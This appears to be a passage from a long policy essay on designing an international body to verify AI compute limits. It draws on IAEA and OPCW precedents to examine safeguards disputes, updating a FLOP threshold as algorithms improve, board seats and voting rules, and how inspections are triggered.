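Most of the people Hibbs spoke to thought Russia's real complaint was about the United States. Rockwood was puzzled, because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, since it has nuclear weapons, has no comprehensive agreement itself. But the request for a list of factors was reasonable whatever Russia's motive, and other states shared the worry about the protocol.

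The secretariat's first answer, an 11-page report in August 2013, made matters worse. According to Mayhew, one senior official told the board that the state-level concept differed from the earlier "integrated safeguards", while another said they were the same. The secretariat then invited written questions from all members and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014.

The result was the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which runs to about 60 pages. The secretariat promised not to create new rights or obligations or reinterpret existing ones. It would use the protocol's measures only where the protocol was in force, and it would not judge a state's intentions when analysing routes to a weapon. It also gave a closed list of six factors: the type of agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn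 about the state; the state's nuclear capabilities; the quality of its own accounting; the agency's ability to use particular measures there; the state's cooperation; and the agency's past experience with it. "Cooperation" still leaves room for opinion, but a government can at least dispute a named factor without attacking the whole method.

The board took note of the document in September 2014. Mayhew says that taking note usually amounts to approval at the IAEA, while Rockwood calls it a neutral acknowledgement. The ambiguity was probably useful because it let the secretariat carry on without Russia having endorsed anything. At the General Conference a week later, Brazil, which has no Additional Protocol, proposed a paragraph stressing that the agency must respect the agreements states had signed. Algeria supported it, according to the IAEA record.

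Hibbs (2014) reported in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* that Russia was still raising the problem of self-interested information at a symposium that October. The secretariat went ahead anyway, and by the end of 2019 it had written plans for 131 states, which held 97% of the safeguarded material in countries with comprehensive agreements. Rauf still regards the approach as politicised. He blames intelligence that the agency may not show to the accused state, the concept's American origins, and the rivalry between Washington and Moscow.

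The secretariat therefore kept its method but lost two years and some flexibility, since adding a seventh factor to a list it called exhaustive would start another dispute. A compute inspectorate could avoid much of that delay by publishing its criteria for choosing data centres before its first inspection.

### Rockwood and Joyner on undeclared material

The dispute also revived the question of whether the standard agreement covers undeclared material. Laura Rockwood, who worked in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013, says it plainly does. The agreement refers to "all" material, and its drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what a state had reported. The board confirmed this reading before anyone had thought of the Additional Protocol. In her view, the protocol gave the agency better tools for using authority it already had.

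Daniel Joyner, a professor of international law, noted in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* that the agency must apply safeguards "in accordance with the terms of" the agreement, and that those terms contain only one procedure for suspected undeclared material, the special inspection. The agency has hardly ever used special inspections, and they normally need the state's agreement. Joyner found it absurd that governments would grant a sweeping power and then omit the means of exercising half of it. He argued that Rockwood's reading would even mean the Additional Protocol reduces the agency's authority, because the protocol limits where inspectors can go. He also quoted the IAEA's official history and a memoir by Mohamed ElBaradei, its former director-general, both of which describe the early system as a check on what states had declared.

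Joyner argued that the board's decisions are irrelevant because each safeguards agreement is a treaty between the agency and one state, and the board has no power to interpret it. He cited the International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, but that judgment supports his argument less than he suggests. The court declined to rely on resolutions that Japan had not supported, but it accepted that a treaty body's recommendations can bear on interpretation when members adopt them by consensus.

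Rockwood's reading fits the text better. The clause that lets the board act without proof of diversion covers all material "required to be safeguarded", which includes material the state should have declared but didn't. Special inspections would also have little purpose if the agency's authority covered only what the state had declared. Joyner's argument is stronger on how the system worked before 1991, and on how odd it is to impose a duty with so few routine means of carrying it out.

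No tribunal has settled the matter. The agreement provides for arbitration over its meaning but exempts any finding by the board that it cannot rule out diversion, so a state in Iran's position cannot appeal one. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid most of this dispute by writing "declared and undeclared" into the article on scope and attaching a routine procedure to each.

### Four ways to change the rules

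| Route | Who must agree | Example | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full amendment | A large share of members, usually through ratification at home | IAEA members voted in 1999 to enlarge the board, which still has 35 seats | Too few governments ratify |
| New protocol | Each state that joins | The Additional Protocol | The states of most concern stay out |
| Technical annex | Members, by silence or by a conference vote | The chemical weapons schedules in 2019 | Members dispute whether a change is technical |
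| Delegation | The secretariat, after consulting members | The state-level concept | Members accuse the staff of overreach |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for an annex. It lists controlled chemicals in three schedules. Amending the treaty itself requires a conference at which no member votes against the change. To change a schedule, a member sends a proposal to the director-general, and the executive council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change, it passes unless a member objects within another 90 days. An objection sends the matter to the annual conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change takes effect after 180 days.

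Members first used this procedure to add chemicals after March 2018, when attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the schedules. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents that October. Russia, which denied British accusations that it was behind the attack, proposed a rival list. The council backed the Western proposal in January 2019, and an objection sent it to the conference. In November the conference adopted by consensus both that proposal and a shortened version of Russia's. The new entries took effect in June 2020.

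The procedure survived a bitter quarrel, probably because both sides got something and neither could count on blocking a vote. The convention also bars members from using the procedure to change the rules that apply exclusively to challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that one member can demand of another. An AI treaty could make a similar distinction by putting numbers and technical definitions in the annex and rights of access in the main text.

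An annex can still lead to disputes if the text does not say who may undo a change. The IAEA and a state can revise the detailed arrangements under a safeguards agreement without amending the agreement. A revision of this kind in 2003 gave Iran a duty to provide early design information, which it stopped honouring in 2021. The agency says neither party can withdraw from such a revision alone.

### How a compute threshold ages

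A nerve agent on a schedule stays as toxic as it was, but a FLOP threshold becomes looser every year. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, a developer who stays just under a fixed threshold can train a model that would originally have needed this much compute:

permitted effective compute = threshold × g^t

With *g* = 3 and *t* = 2, the multiplier is 9. By then, a treaty that capped runs at 10²⁶ FLOP would allow models that once took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. To keep the original limit on capability, members would have to cut the threshold to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

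Three is a conservative value. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as such and cites a newer estimate of about 6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses 3.22, which would give a multiplier of about 10 after two years. But that number, from work published in 2025, measures how quickly better algorithms cut the price of running open models, and a training threshold depends on the cost of training them. The newest estimate for training, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

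The table applies these values to a 10²⁶ threshold after two years. The last column covers the earlier example of a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which needs about eight years to reach the original threshold.

| *g* | Capability the old threshold now allows | Threshold that keeps the original limit | Time a 1,000-chip site needs to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 years |
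| 3 | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11 months |
| 10 | 100 times | 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days |
| 50 | 2,500 times | 4 × 10²² FLOP | 28 hours |

If Epoch AI's best guess is right, then, a site too small to matter when the treaty began could break the treaty's intended limit in a month. Members would have to update the list of sites to inspect along with the threshold. The chemical weapons procedure would be too slow, since it took about 20 months from proposal to effect. In that time, a threshold would loosen about 6-fold at *g* = 3 and 46-fold at *g* = 10. One draft AI agreement includes a thirty-day emergency rule.

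### Why nobody can fix *g* in advance

The estimates vary so much because the data are poor. Developers seldom publish their training compute, and benchmarks stop being useful once models score near the top. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from 3× to 60× per year. The top figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each capability level, that paper fits a trend line to the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute, then averages the slopes using subjective weights. Epoch AI warns that such trend lines are often based on only a handful of models.

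A treaty that caps compute could also change the rate of algorithmic progress it is meant to track. Some improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which switching from an older design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If much of the past progress came from growing scale, a cap would slow future progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises this possibility but adds that researchers may have developed such methods because compute was growing. Under a lasting limit, they might get better at small runs instead.

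There is already some evidence that a cap on computing power would only weakly slow AI progress, because better software can train a model with less computation. In a public contest to train a small language model on standard hardware, volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. That was a 33-fold speed-up in roughly two years, or nearly 6-fold a year, with no increase in scale. Part of the gain came from tuning a program that nobody had yet optimised, so the rate may not carry over to frontier models.

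AI systems now do some of the research, which could push *g* above estimates based on older models. In November, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reported that the evaluation group METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

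Better training data complicates the count further. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case in which the smaller model kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of its training compute. If the annex counts only the final run, a state could train a large model before the treaty takes effect, or rent access to a foreign one, and then use its outputs to train capable models below the threshold. The definition of a training run therefore needs to be as easy to update as the threshold.

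### What to put in the annex

Since members cannot agree on *g* in advance, they could agree on a procedure for lowering the threshold. Under the annex, the threshold might fall by a set factor each year unless members vote to change that factor. A technical panel would publish its estimate of *g* before each review. A government that wanted a looser limit would then need to win a vote, whereas under a fixed threshold it only needs to block any vote to lower the threshold.

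Such a schedule can be wrong in either direction. If the annex uses a figure of 3 and the true figure is 10, the threshold is 11 times too loose after two years. If those figures are reversed, it is 11 times too tight, and inspectors spend their time on universities and small companies. A threshold that is too tight is easier to correct, because the people it burdens will complain, but it also gives a hostile member a good example of overreach. It would be safer for the members to set the number and for the secretariat to decide how to measure runs and which sites to visit. A director-general who lowered the threshold alone would face the question Russia raised in 2012, about who makes policy, and would have a weaker answer than the IAEA had.

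Members could also measure the models themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A perplexity limit would not loosen as training became more efficient, because it applies to the trained model's performance. Microsoft has since scored one of its models on OpenAI's test data, so models from different companies can be compared, at least when they split text into units in the same way.

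As Pachocki acknowledges, teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit alone would have missed most of the company's progress in that period. To measure perplexity, inspectors would also need access to the trained model, and test data that every government trusted, whereas they can estimate a run's FLOP beforehand from the number of chips and the planned hours. An annex could set a threshold for each measure and require a review when a run crosses either one.

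No updating procedure will keep a FLOP threshold useful indefinitely. One H100-equivalent running for a year at 40% of peak speed performs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. A threshold that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to that level in about four years if *g* stayed at 10, or about eight if it stayed at 3. *The Closing Window* concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A treaty meant to outlast its FLOP threshold needs a scope clause that covers dangerous training by any method, so that members can replace the threshold without renegotiating the mandate.

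## Choosing seats, majorities and vetoes

Updating a mandate, for example by lowering a FLOP threshold, requires a vote, so the charter has to specify who sits on the board, how many members must agree, and what happens when too few do. These rules can change the outcome. The resolution that referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 would have failed by one vote if the IAEA's board had needed the support of two-thirds of all its members.

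### Who gets a seat, and why

Under Article VI of the IAEA's statute, the outgoing 35-seat board each year designates the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" to sit on the next board. If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the board also designates the most advanced member from that region. In practice this fills 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, mostly by regional quota, and most of them cannot serve two terms in a row.

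The founders reserved seats so that the states supplying nuclear material and expertise would take part continuously. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces the argument to the drafting talks of 1956. Belgium, then a major uranium producer, argued that there would be no agency without the producers. India warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation". Egypt thought that states claiming superior technology should have to prove it.

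Reserved seats make it easy to bring in a new power. When China joined the IAEA in 1984, the board agreed without discussion to create a designated seat for it, and China took the seat more than five years before the amendment creating it came into force. African, Middle Eastern and South Asian states have sought more elected seats since 1977 without getting them. The IAEA's members voted in 1999 to enlarge the board to 43, but two-thirds of them must also ratify the change. By 2025, 68 had done so, while the number required had risen from 96 in 2007 to 120 because new states kept joining. At the current pace of fewer than two ratifications a year, the change would take at least another 25 years.

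As a result, the share of members with a seat has fallen from 38% in 1957 to about 19%. Twelve states cannot stand for election because they belong to no regional group, and the groups choose whom to admit. Kazakhstan, the world's largest producer of uranium, tried for three decades to join one. In 2025 it announced that it would run for a seat the Philippines expected to win, and the Far East group admitted it. An AI charter could avoid this problem by assigning every member to a group from the start.

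The OPCW's council has 41 members and no permanent seats. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each region has a quota, and 16 of the seats should normally go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. All OPCW member states vote in council elections, so a major power can lose. In November 2023, Russia failed to win re-election for the first time since the OPCW began work in 1997. This pleased governments that blamed Russia for the Salisbury poisoning, but a power outside the council has less reason to defend the council's authority. The United States and China would probably refuse to join an AI body that could vote them off its board.

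The UN Charter names the Security Council's five permanent members, who sit with ten elected ones. Their seats are secure, but the list still reflects the balance of power in 1945. In some smaller bodies, every member takes part and all must agree. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes two of them: the commission that oversaw the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology.

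To reserve seats for the states most advanced in AI, drafters would have to define "advanced". If they counted chips in use, states that host large data centres for foreign companies would qualify. If they counted chipmaking, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would have strong claims, but China would certainly oppose separate membership for Taiwan. The IAEA never found a good formula either. In 1988 a working group tested six ways of sharing out seats, including by population, research capacity and financial contribution, and concluded that no single factor was enough. Drafters of an AI charter could list several criteria and let the outgoing board weigh them each year. That would keep the board's membership up to date, but it would invite the complaint Iran has made since 2015 about the IAEA board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

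### How few members can block a decision

A blocking minority is the smallest group of members that can stop a decision under a given voting rule. If a board has *n* members and a decision needs *q* votes in favour:

blocking minority = n − q + 1

The OPCW's council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all 41 members, so a proposal needs 28 votes and any 14 members can block it by voting no, abstaining or being absent. Sponsors can reach that threshold, as they did in November 2016, when the council condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons with exactly 28 votes.

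The IAEA's board takes most decisions by a majority of those voting. Under its *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, a governor who abstains counts as not voting, and a tie defeats the proposal. The budget and the appointment of the director-general need two-thirds of those voting, so 12 members can block either if all 35 vote. In 1985 Belgium said that no plan to enlarge the board had any chance unless it preserved this "blocking third".

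| Body | Rule | Votes needed | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA board (35), most decisions | Majority of those voting | 18 if all vote | 18 if all vote |
| IAEA board (35), budget and director-general | Two-thirds of those voting | 24 if all vote | 12 if all vote |
| OPCW council (41), matters of substance | Two-thirds of all members | 28 | 14 |
| Security Council (15), matters of substance | Nine votes, with no permanent member against | 9 | 7 members, or 1 permanent member |
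| Wassenaar Arrangement | Consensus | No objections | 1 |

Seven of the Security Council's elected members can therefore also block a decision by refusing to support it. The founders intended elected members to have some influence. Britain objected that a simple majority on the original 11-member Council would let the five permanent members pass any decision with one extra vote, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit on the Security Council in 2022*. The founders settled on a requirement of seven votes.

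The IAEA also has a less obvious blocking minority. Its board needs a quorum of two-thirds of its governors, which is 24, so any 12 can prevent a decision by staying away, even one that needs only a simple majority. On 9 September 2026, 12 members did not vote for the Iran resolution. If all 12 had walked out, the remaining 23 could not have adopted it. Eight of the 12 had chosen not to take sides, so a joint walkout was never likely, but a more determined group could stage one. An AI charter could provide that if a meeting lacks a quorum, the board meets again within days and decides with the members who attend.

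### The vote of 9 September 2026 under other rules

The IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia and China among the three opponents and eight members abstaining. The remaining member could not vote because it was behind on its contributions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). An IAEA member loses its vote once it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years, unless the General Conference excuses it.

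Of the 35 members, then, 26 cast a vote that counted. The table applies other voting rules to the same votes.

| Rule | Votes needed | Result with 23 in favour | Effect of an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of those voting (the actual rule) | 14 of 26 | Passes with 9 to spare | Drops out of the count |
| Two-thirds of those voting | 18 of 26 | Passes with 5 to spare | Drops out of the count |
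| Majority of all members | 18 of 35 | Passes with 5 to spare | Works as a no |
| Two-thirds of all members | 24 of 35 | Fails by 1 | Works as a no |
| Majority of those voting, with a veto for Russia and China | 14 of 26, and neither against | Fails | Lets the decision through if a veto holder abstains |
| Consensus | No objections | Fails, with 3 objections | Lets the decision through |

If the eight abstainers had all voted no, the resolution would still have passed by a simple majority, 23 to 11. It would also have passed under a rule requiring two-thirds of those voting, because two-thirds of 34 is 22.7. Under a rule requiring two-thirds of all members, the switch would have made no difference, because abstentions already have the same effect as votes against. The resolution would have needed 24 votes under that rule, so one abstainer voting yes would have been enough.

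Abstaining keeps a government neutral in a dispute only if the vote count excludes abstentions. If a proposal needs yes votes from a set share of all members, abstaining helps the accused state. Under consensus, abstaining helps the proposal's sponsors, because only an objection can block the decision.

The result also depends on whether the member in arrears is counted. If "all members" includes a state that has lost its vote, the resolution needed 24 votes and failed. If the charter counts only the 34 members entitled to vote, the resolution needed 23 and passed. A case against one state could therefore depend on whether a third country has paid its dues, so an AI charter should specify which members it counts.

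None of the six resolutions against Iran between June 2024 and September 2026 received 24 votes, so under the OPCW's rule the IAEA's board might have adopted none of them. However, governments vote with the rules in mind. If the sponsors had needed 24 votes in September, they would have lobbied harder for one more, and Russia and China would have worked harder to prevent it. Russia and China may also have put little effort into a vote they knew they would lose, so the tally probably understates the opposition they could have organised.

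### What happens when the board cannot decide

How a charter words the question put to its board often determines what happens by default. Suppose a board of 35 needs two-thirds of all its members, or 24 votes, to make a decision, and it splits 23 to 3, as the IAEA's did in September. If the board must vote to send inspectors, the 23 supporters fall one vote short and nobody goes. If inspectors go unless the board votes to stop them, the three opponents fall 21 votes short and the inspection goes ahead. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the second approach for challenge inspections.

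The IAEA's routine inspections need no vote, because each state's safeguards agreement already authorises them. A deadlock in Vienna therefore doesn't stop them, at least on paper. New START depended much more on both sides' continued cooperation. Its commission had two members and decided by consensus, so it could do nothing if one stayed away. It last met in October 2021, according to Wasil and colleagues. Russia halted on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in 2026.

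Some bodies use a silence procedure, under which a proposal takes effect unless someone objects by a deadline. The Far East group admitted Kazakhstan this way. The procedure allows a government that dislikes a proposal to let it pass without being seen to accept it. But a single objection can stop the proposal, so the procedure needs a vote as a fallback, like the one for changes to the chemical weapons schedules.

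For an AI body, the default during a deadlock should depend on whether a delay would cause a permanent loss. Monitoring should continue, because inspectors cannot go back and record how chips were used last month. New penalties should wait for a decision, since members can still impose them a month later. The drawback is that a state with a real complaint about inspectors' conduct must put up with them while the board argues. A narrow right to pause one disputed measure for a few days, with the data sealed on site in the meantime, would partly address this.

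Several of the IAEA's procedural rules would also need changing for an AI body:

- If a government challenges the board's competence to adopt a proposal, the board votes on the challenge first, by simple majority. This gives a quick answer to a contested mandate, but the board is judging its own powers and is unlikely to persuade the losing side.
- The board cannot reconsider a rejected proposal for four months unless two-thirds of those voting agree. In that time the 50,000-chip site described earlier could finish two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, so an AI charter should make an exception for new evidence.
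- A simple majority can decide that further kinds of question need two-thirds. An accused state's friends could use this to raise the bar just before a vote, so the charter itself should fix the majority for each kind of decision.

The IAEA rule that any board member can call a meeting, normally at three days' notice, is worth copying because it means the board does not have to wait for its next regular session.

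### Would the major powers join without a veto?

Governments accepted the Security Council veto in 1945 because they feared there would be no United Nations without it. At the San Francisco conference, the Australian delegate, H. V. Evatt, tried to narrow the veto and lost by 20 votes to 10, according to New World Encyclopedia's *United Nations Security Council*. The same argument for a veto applies to AI chips. If the United States or China stayed out, inspectors would miss a large part of the world's computing power, and the other country would have little reason to accept limits.

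A veto can also protect a state that expects always to be outvoted. Mayhew reports that in 1961 the Soviet Union complained that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority" on the IAEA's board, and wanted the seats divided equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. China could make the same complaint about an AI board full of American allies. A permanent minority has good reason to attack the body's authority. After the September vote, Murphy reported, Iran's mission objected that the IAEA's board had acted "nonconsensually", although the statute doesn't require consensus.

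But the major powers have joined inspection bodies in which they have no veto. Both superpowers were founding members of the IAEA, whose board has none. They risked little, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty later required comprehensive safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons. The OPCW is better evidence, because the United States and Russia had the world's two largest stocks of chemical weapons and both agreed to destroy them under inspection by a body in which neither had a veto. Congress then passed a law in 1998 that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which is a kind of veto. Drafters who keep a veto out of the charter may therefore not prevent states from creating one in domestic law.

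The main objection to vetoes is that they protect the states most able to break the rules. Only a few countries could carry out a large forbidden training run, and those countries would demand vetoes. A veto holder could also protect its allies. In September, a veto for either Russia or China would have stopped the referral, although neither was the accused state. A holder may not even need to use its veto, because inspectors who expect one could decide that a case is not worth bringing.

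Washington and Beijing would probably insist on some protection against being outvoted, but the OPCW shows that this protection need not be a veto over every decision. A veto over inspections would do the most harm, because other governments would lose the evidence they need to respond on their own.

### Options short of a full veto

**Weighted votes** give more say to members with more at stake. At the International Monetary Fund, votes broadly follow financial contributions. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block those decisions alone. Weighting votes by chips could produce an equally lopsided result. If one state had 60% of the chips, another 20% and everyone else 20%, only the first could block a two-thirds decision alone, so the second would be unlikely to sign.

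The charter could instead fix the shares at, say, 30% for each of the two leading states and 40% for the rest. Under a two-thirds rule, neither leading state could block a decision alone, but either could with a few allies. To overrule one of them, the other would need the support of nearly all the remaining members. Fixed shares would go out of date, however. Shares based on chip counts would reward states for building more chips, but they would also penalize states for hiding chips from inspectors, since hidden chips would earn no votes.

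**Double majorities** require a proposal to win both in the whole body and in a smaller group within it. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, members can tighten limits on listed chemicals with the support of two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The September resolution would have passed a similar test requiring a majority of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, since the United States, Britain and France supported it and Russia and China did not.

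This works poorly if the leading group is too small. If the group were only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would in effect have a veto. Adding Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, for example, would remove the veto but leave China expecting to be outvoted. A leading group that both powers could accept would need several members that regularly side with neither, and few such states have much computing power.

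**A veto can cover penalties but not inspections**, roughly as in the nuclear system, where no state has a veto on the IAEA's board but five have one in the Security Council. Russia and China therefore could not prevent the referral in September. The Council also exempts some of its own decisions from the veto. The United Nations' *voting system* quotes Article 27 of the UN Charter, under which procedural decisions need any nine votes, so a permanent member cannot veto a debate. An AI charter could exempt more, including sending inspectors, publishing their findings and calling emergency meetings. But a state that expects no penalty can still keep inspectors out, as Iran's case shows.

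**No vote in one's own case** is the easiest of these rules to defend in public. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions on peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can veto penalties against itself. The IAEA's statute has no such rule for its board. The AI body's charter would also have to exclude the accused state from the count. If a decision needs two-thirds of all 35 board members, an abstention by the accused state has the same effect as a vote against. Excluding that state lowers the requirement from 24 votes to 23. The rule does not stop allies from protecting the accused state, and it would not have affected a Russian or Chinese veto in September. It is more useful against a state protected mainly by its own vote, as China or the United States might be in an AI body.

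The charter could combine these options by letting inspections proceed without a vote, requiring two-thirds of those voting for a formal finding, excluding the accused state from that vote, and allowing vetoes only on penalties. With September's votes, this design would have produced the same outcome as the present system, with 23 of 26 supporting the finding and Russia and China able to block any penalty. The outcome would differ more in a case against a veto holder, which could block its own penalty but not the inspection or the finding.

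## Securing access and monitoring that do not wait for a vote

If inspections are to go ahead without a vote, the charter has to say what starts them. Existing treaties use a routine schedule, a request from the secretariat, a board decision or another state's accusation. Researchers have proposed a fifth option for AI, in which inspections start automatically when monitoring data cross a set limit.

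| What starts the inspection | Example | Who can stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine schedule | OPCW visits to chemical plants | The inspected state, by refusing entry | Reaches only declared sites |
| Secretariat's request | IAEA special inspection | The inspected state, by refusing consent | Singles out one country |
| Board decision | Inspections under the nuclear test-ban treaty | 22 of 51 council members | Depends on a majority |
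| Another state's accusation | Challenge inspection for chemical weapons | 31 of 41 council members | Nobody makes the accusation |
| Automatic trigger | None yet | Whoever the charter names | False alarms and disputes over settings |

Routine visits provide most of the monitoring. The OPCW planned 200 inspections of chemical plants for 2025 and had completed 154 of them, in 37 countries, by early October, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). Every country with the relevant industry can expect such visits, so a visit is not an accusation.

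Where a council has a say, whether an inspection goes ahead by default largely determines how easily the council can block it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, 30 of the council's 51 members would have to approve an inspection of a suspected test site, so any 22 could block it by withholding their votes. A challenge inspection for chemical weapons goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote against it, so any 11 can ensure it proceeds by not voting against it.

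### North Korea refuses a special inspection

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection when its ordinary ones do not give it enough information. Before 1993 it had never used the procedure to reach an undeclared site.

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In May the government declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and by July they could see that the two did not match. The mismatch suggested that there was plutonium North Korea had not declared and waste that inspectors had not seen. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director-general, told the Security Council that the plutonium and waste were like two gloves that don't match (IAEA, 1993).

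The agency also had satellite pictures from another source. In September 1992, two officials had visited what looked like a one-storey military store. The pictures, taken during its construction, showed a lower level that landscaping now hid. At a second location, someone had covered an apparent waste store with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees. Blix explained that waste was worth looking for because a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

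Blix first sought an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would accept more easily. When that failed, he formally requested a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work. It had already objected to the IAEA's use of information from a third party. The agency answered that its own samples had raised the doubts, and that military equipment did not exempt a building from inspection. It also offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets.

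The weakness lay in the safeguards agreement. Its clauses, reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), let inspectors go to additional locations only "in agreement with" the state. If the state refuses, the board can declare the visit essential and urgent and call on the state to allow it. The board did this with North Korea on 25 February, without a vote. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board repeated its demand on 18 March, again without a vote, and on 1 April it found North Korea in non-compliance and reported the case to the Security Council.

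North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE International. By November it was also keeping inspectors away from the declared sites they normally visited, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records that North Korea disabled the agency's monitoring equipment in December 2002.

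Blix's board backed his request after 16 days with no recorded opposition, and the process from request to formal finding took 51 days, but inspectors still did not get in. Even a board with no veto and no hostile members would therefore not have been enough to secure access. The request singled out one country during a period of military tension, and the agency could not enter without that country's cooperation.

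Ordinary inspections were more successful. Samples from a declared site exposed the false declaration within about two months, before anyone asked for special access. The Additional Protocol later made some access to undeclared places more ordinary too, at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the political bar for investigating suspect sites is much lower under the protocol, and the agency investigates them much more often. An AI charter could go further by giving the secretariat a yearly quota of visits to unlisted buildings in every large member state, so that a visit to a suspicious warehouse would look much like any other.

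### The challenge inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention was designed to make it almost impossible to block an inspection for political reasons. Under Article IX, any member can request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control. The request goes to the council and the director-general at the same time. The director-general checks that it is complete, starts preparing for the inspection, and must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country.

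The council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request for it. Three quarters of all members must vote to do so, and only on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the council, 39 of its 41 members can vote and 31 must still agree, so nine can block a decision to stop the inspection. The council can keep debating, but this may not delay the inspectors.

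During an inspection, the accused state must let inspectors establish the relevant facts, but it can protect itself by shielding sensitive equipment and offering alternatives to full access. Afterwards the council reviews the report and considers whether the accuser abused its right. If it did, the accuser may have to pay part of the cost.

As of July 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No member had requested the convention's formal investigation of alleged use either. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection.

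Syria is the clearest case of governments avoiding the procedure. In 2013 the OPCW's council created an even stronger inspection right that applied only to Syria. The secretariat had to inspect any site that a member linked to Syria's weapons programme, unless the director-general thought this unwarranted or the states settled the matter by consultation. The council could not stop such an inspection. Nobody used this right either (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Trapp, a chemist who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, thinks governments feared the political risk, and a failed inspection might also have damaged the procedure.

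The rules give states other reasons not to request an inspection. The accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal a spy or the quality of its satellites. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the state has moved the evidence, the accused can claim to be innocent. It can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's plants. For AI, the risk of retaliation would be a major concern for both Washington and Beijing, since a request by either could prompt the other to seek access to its most valuable data centres.

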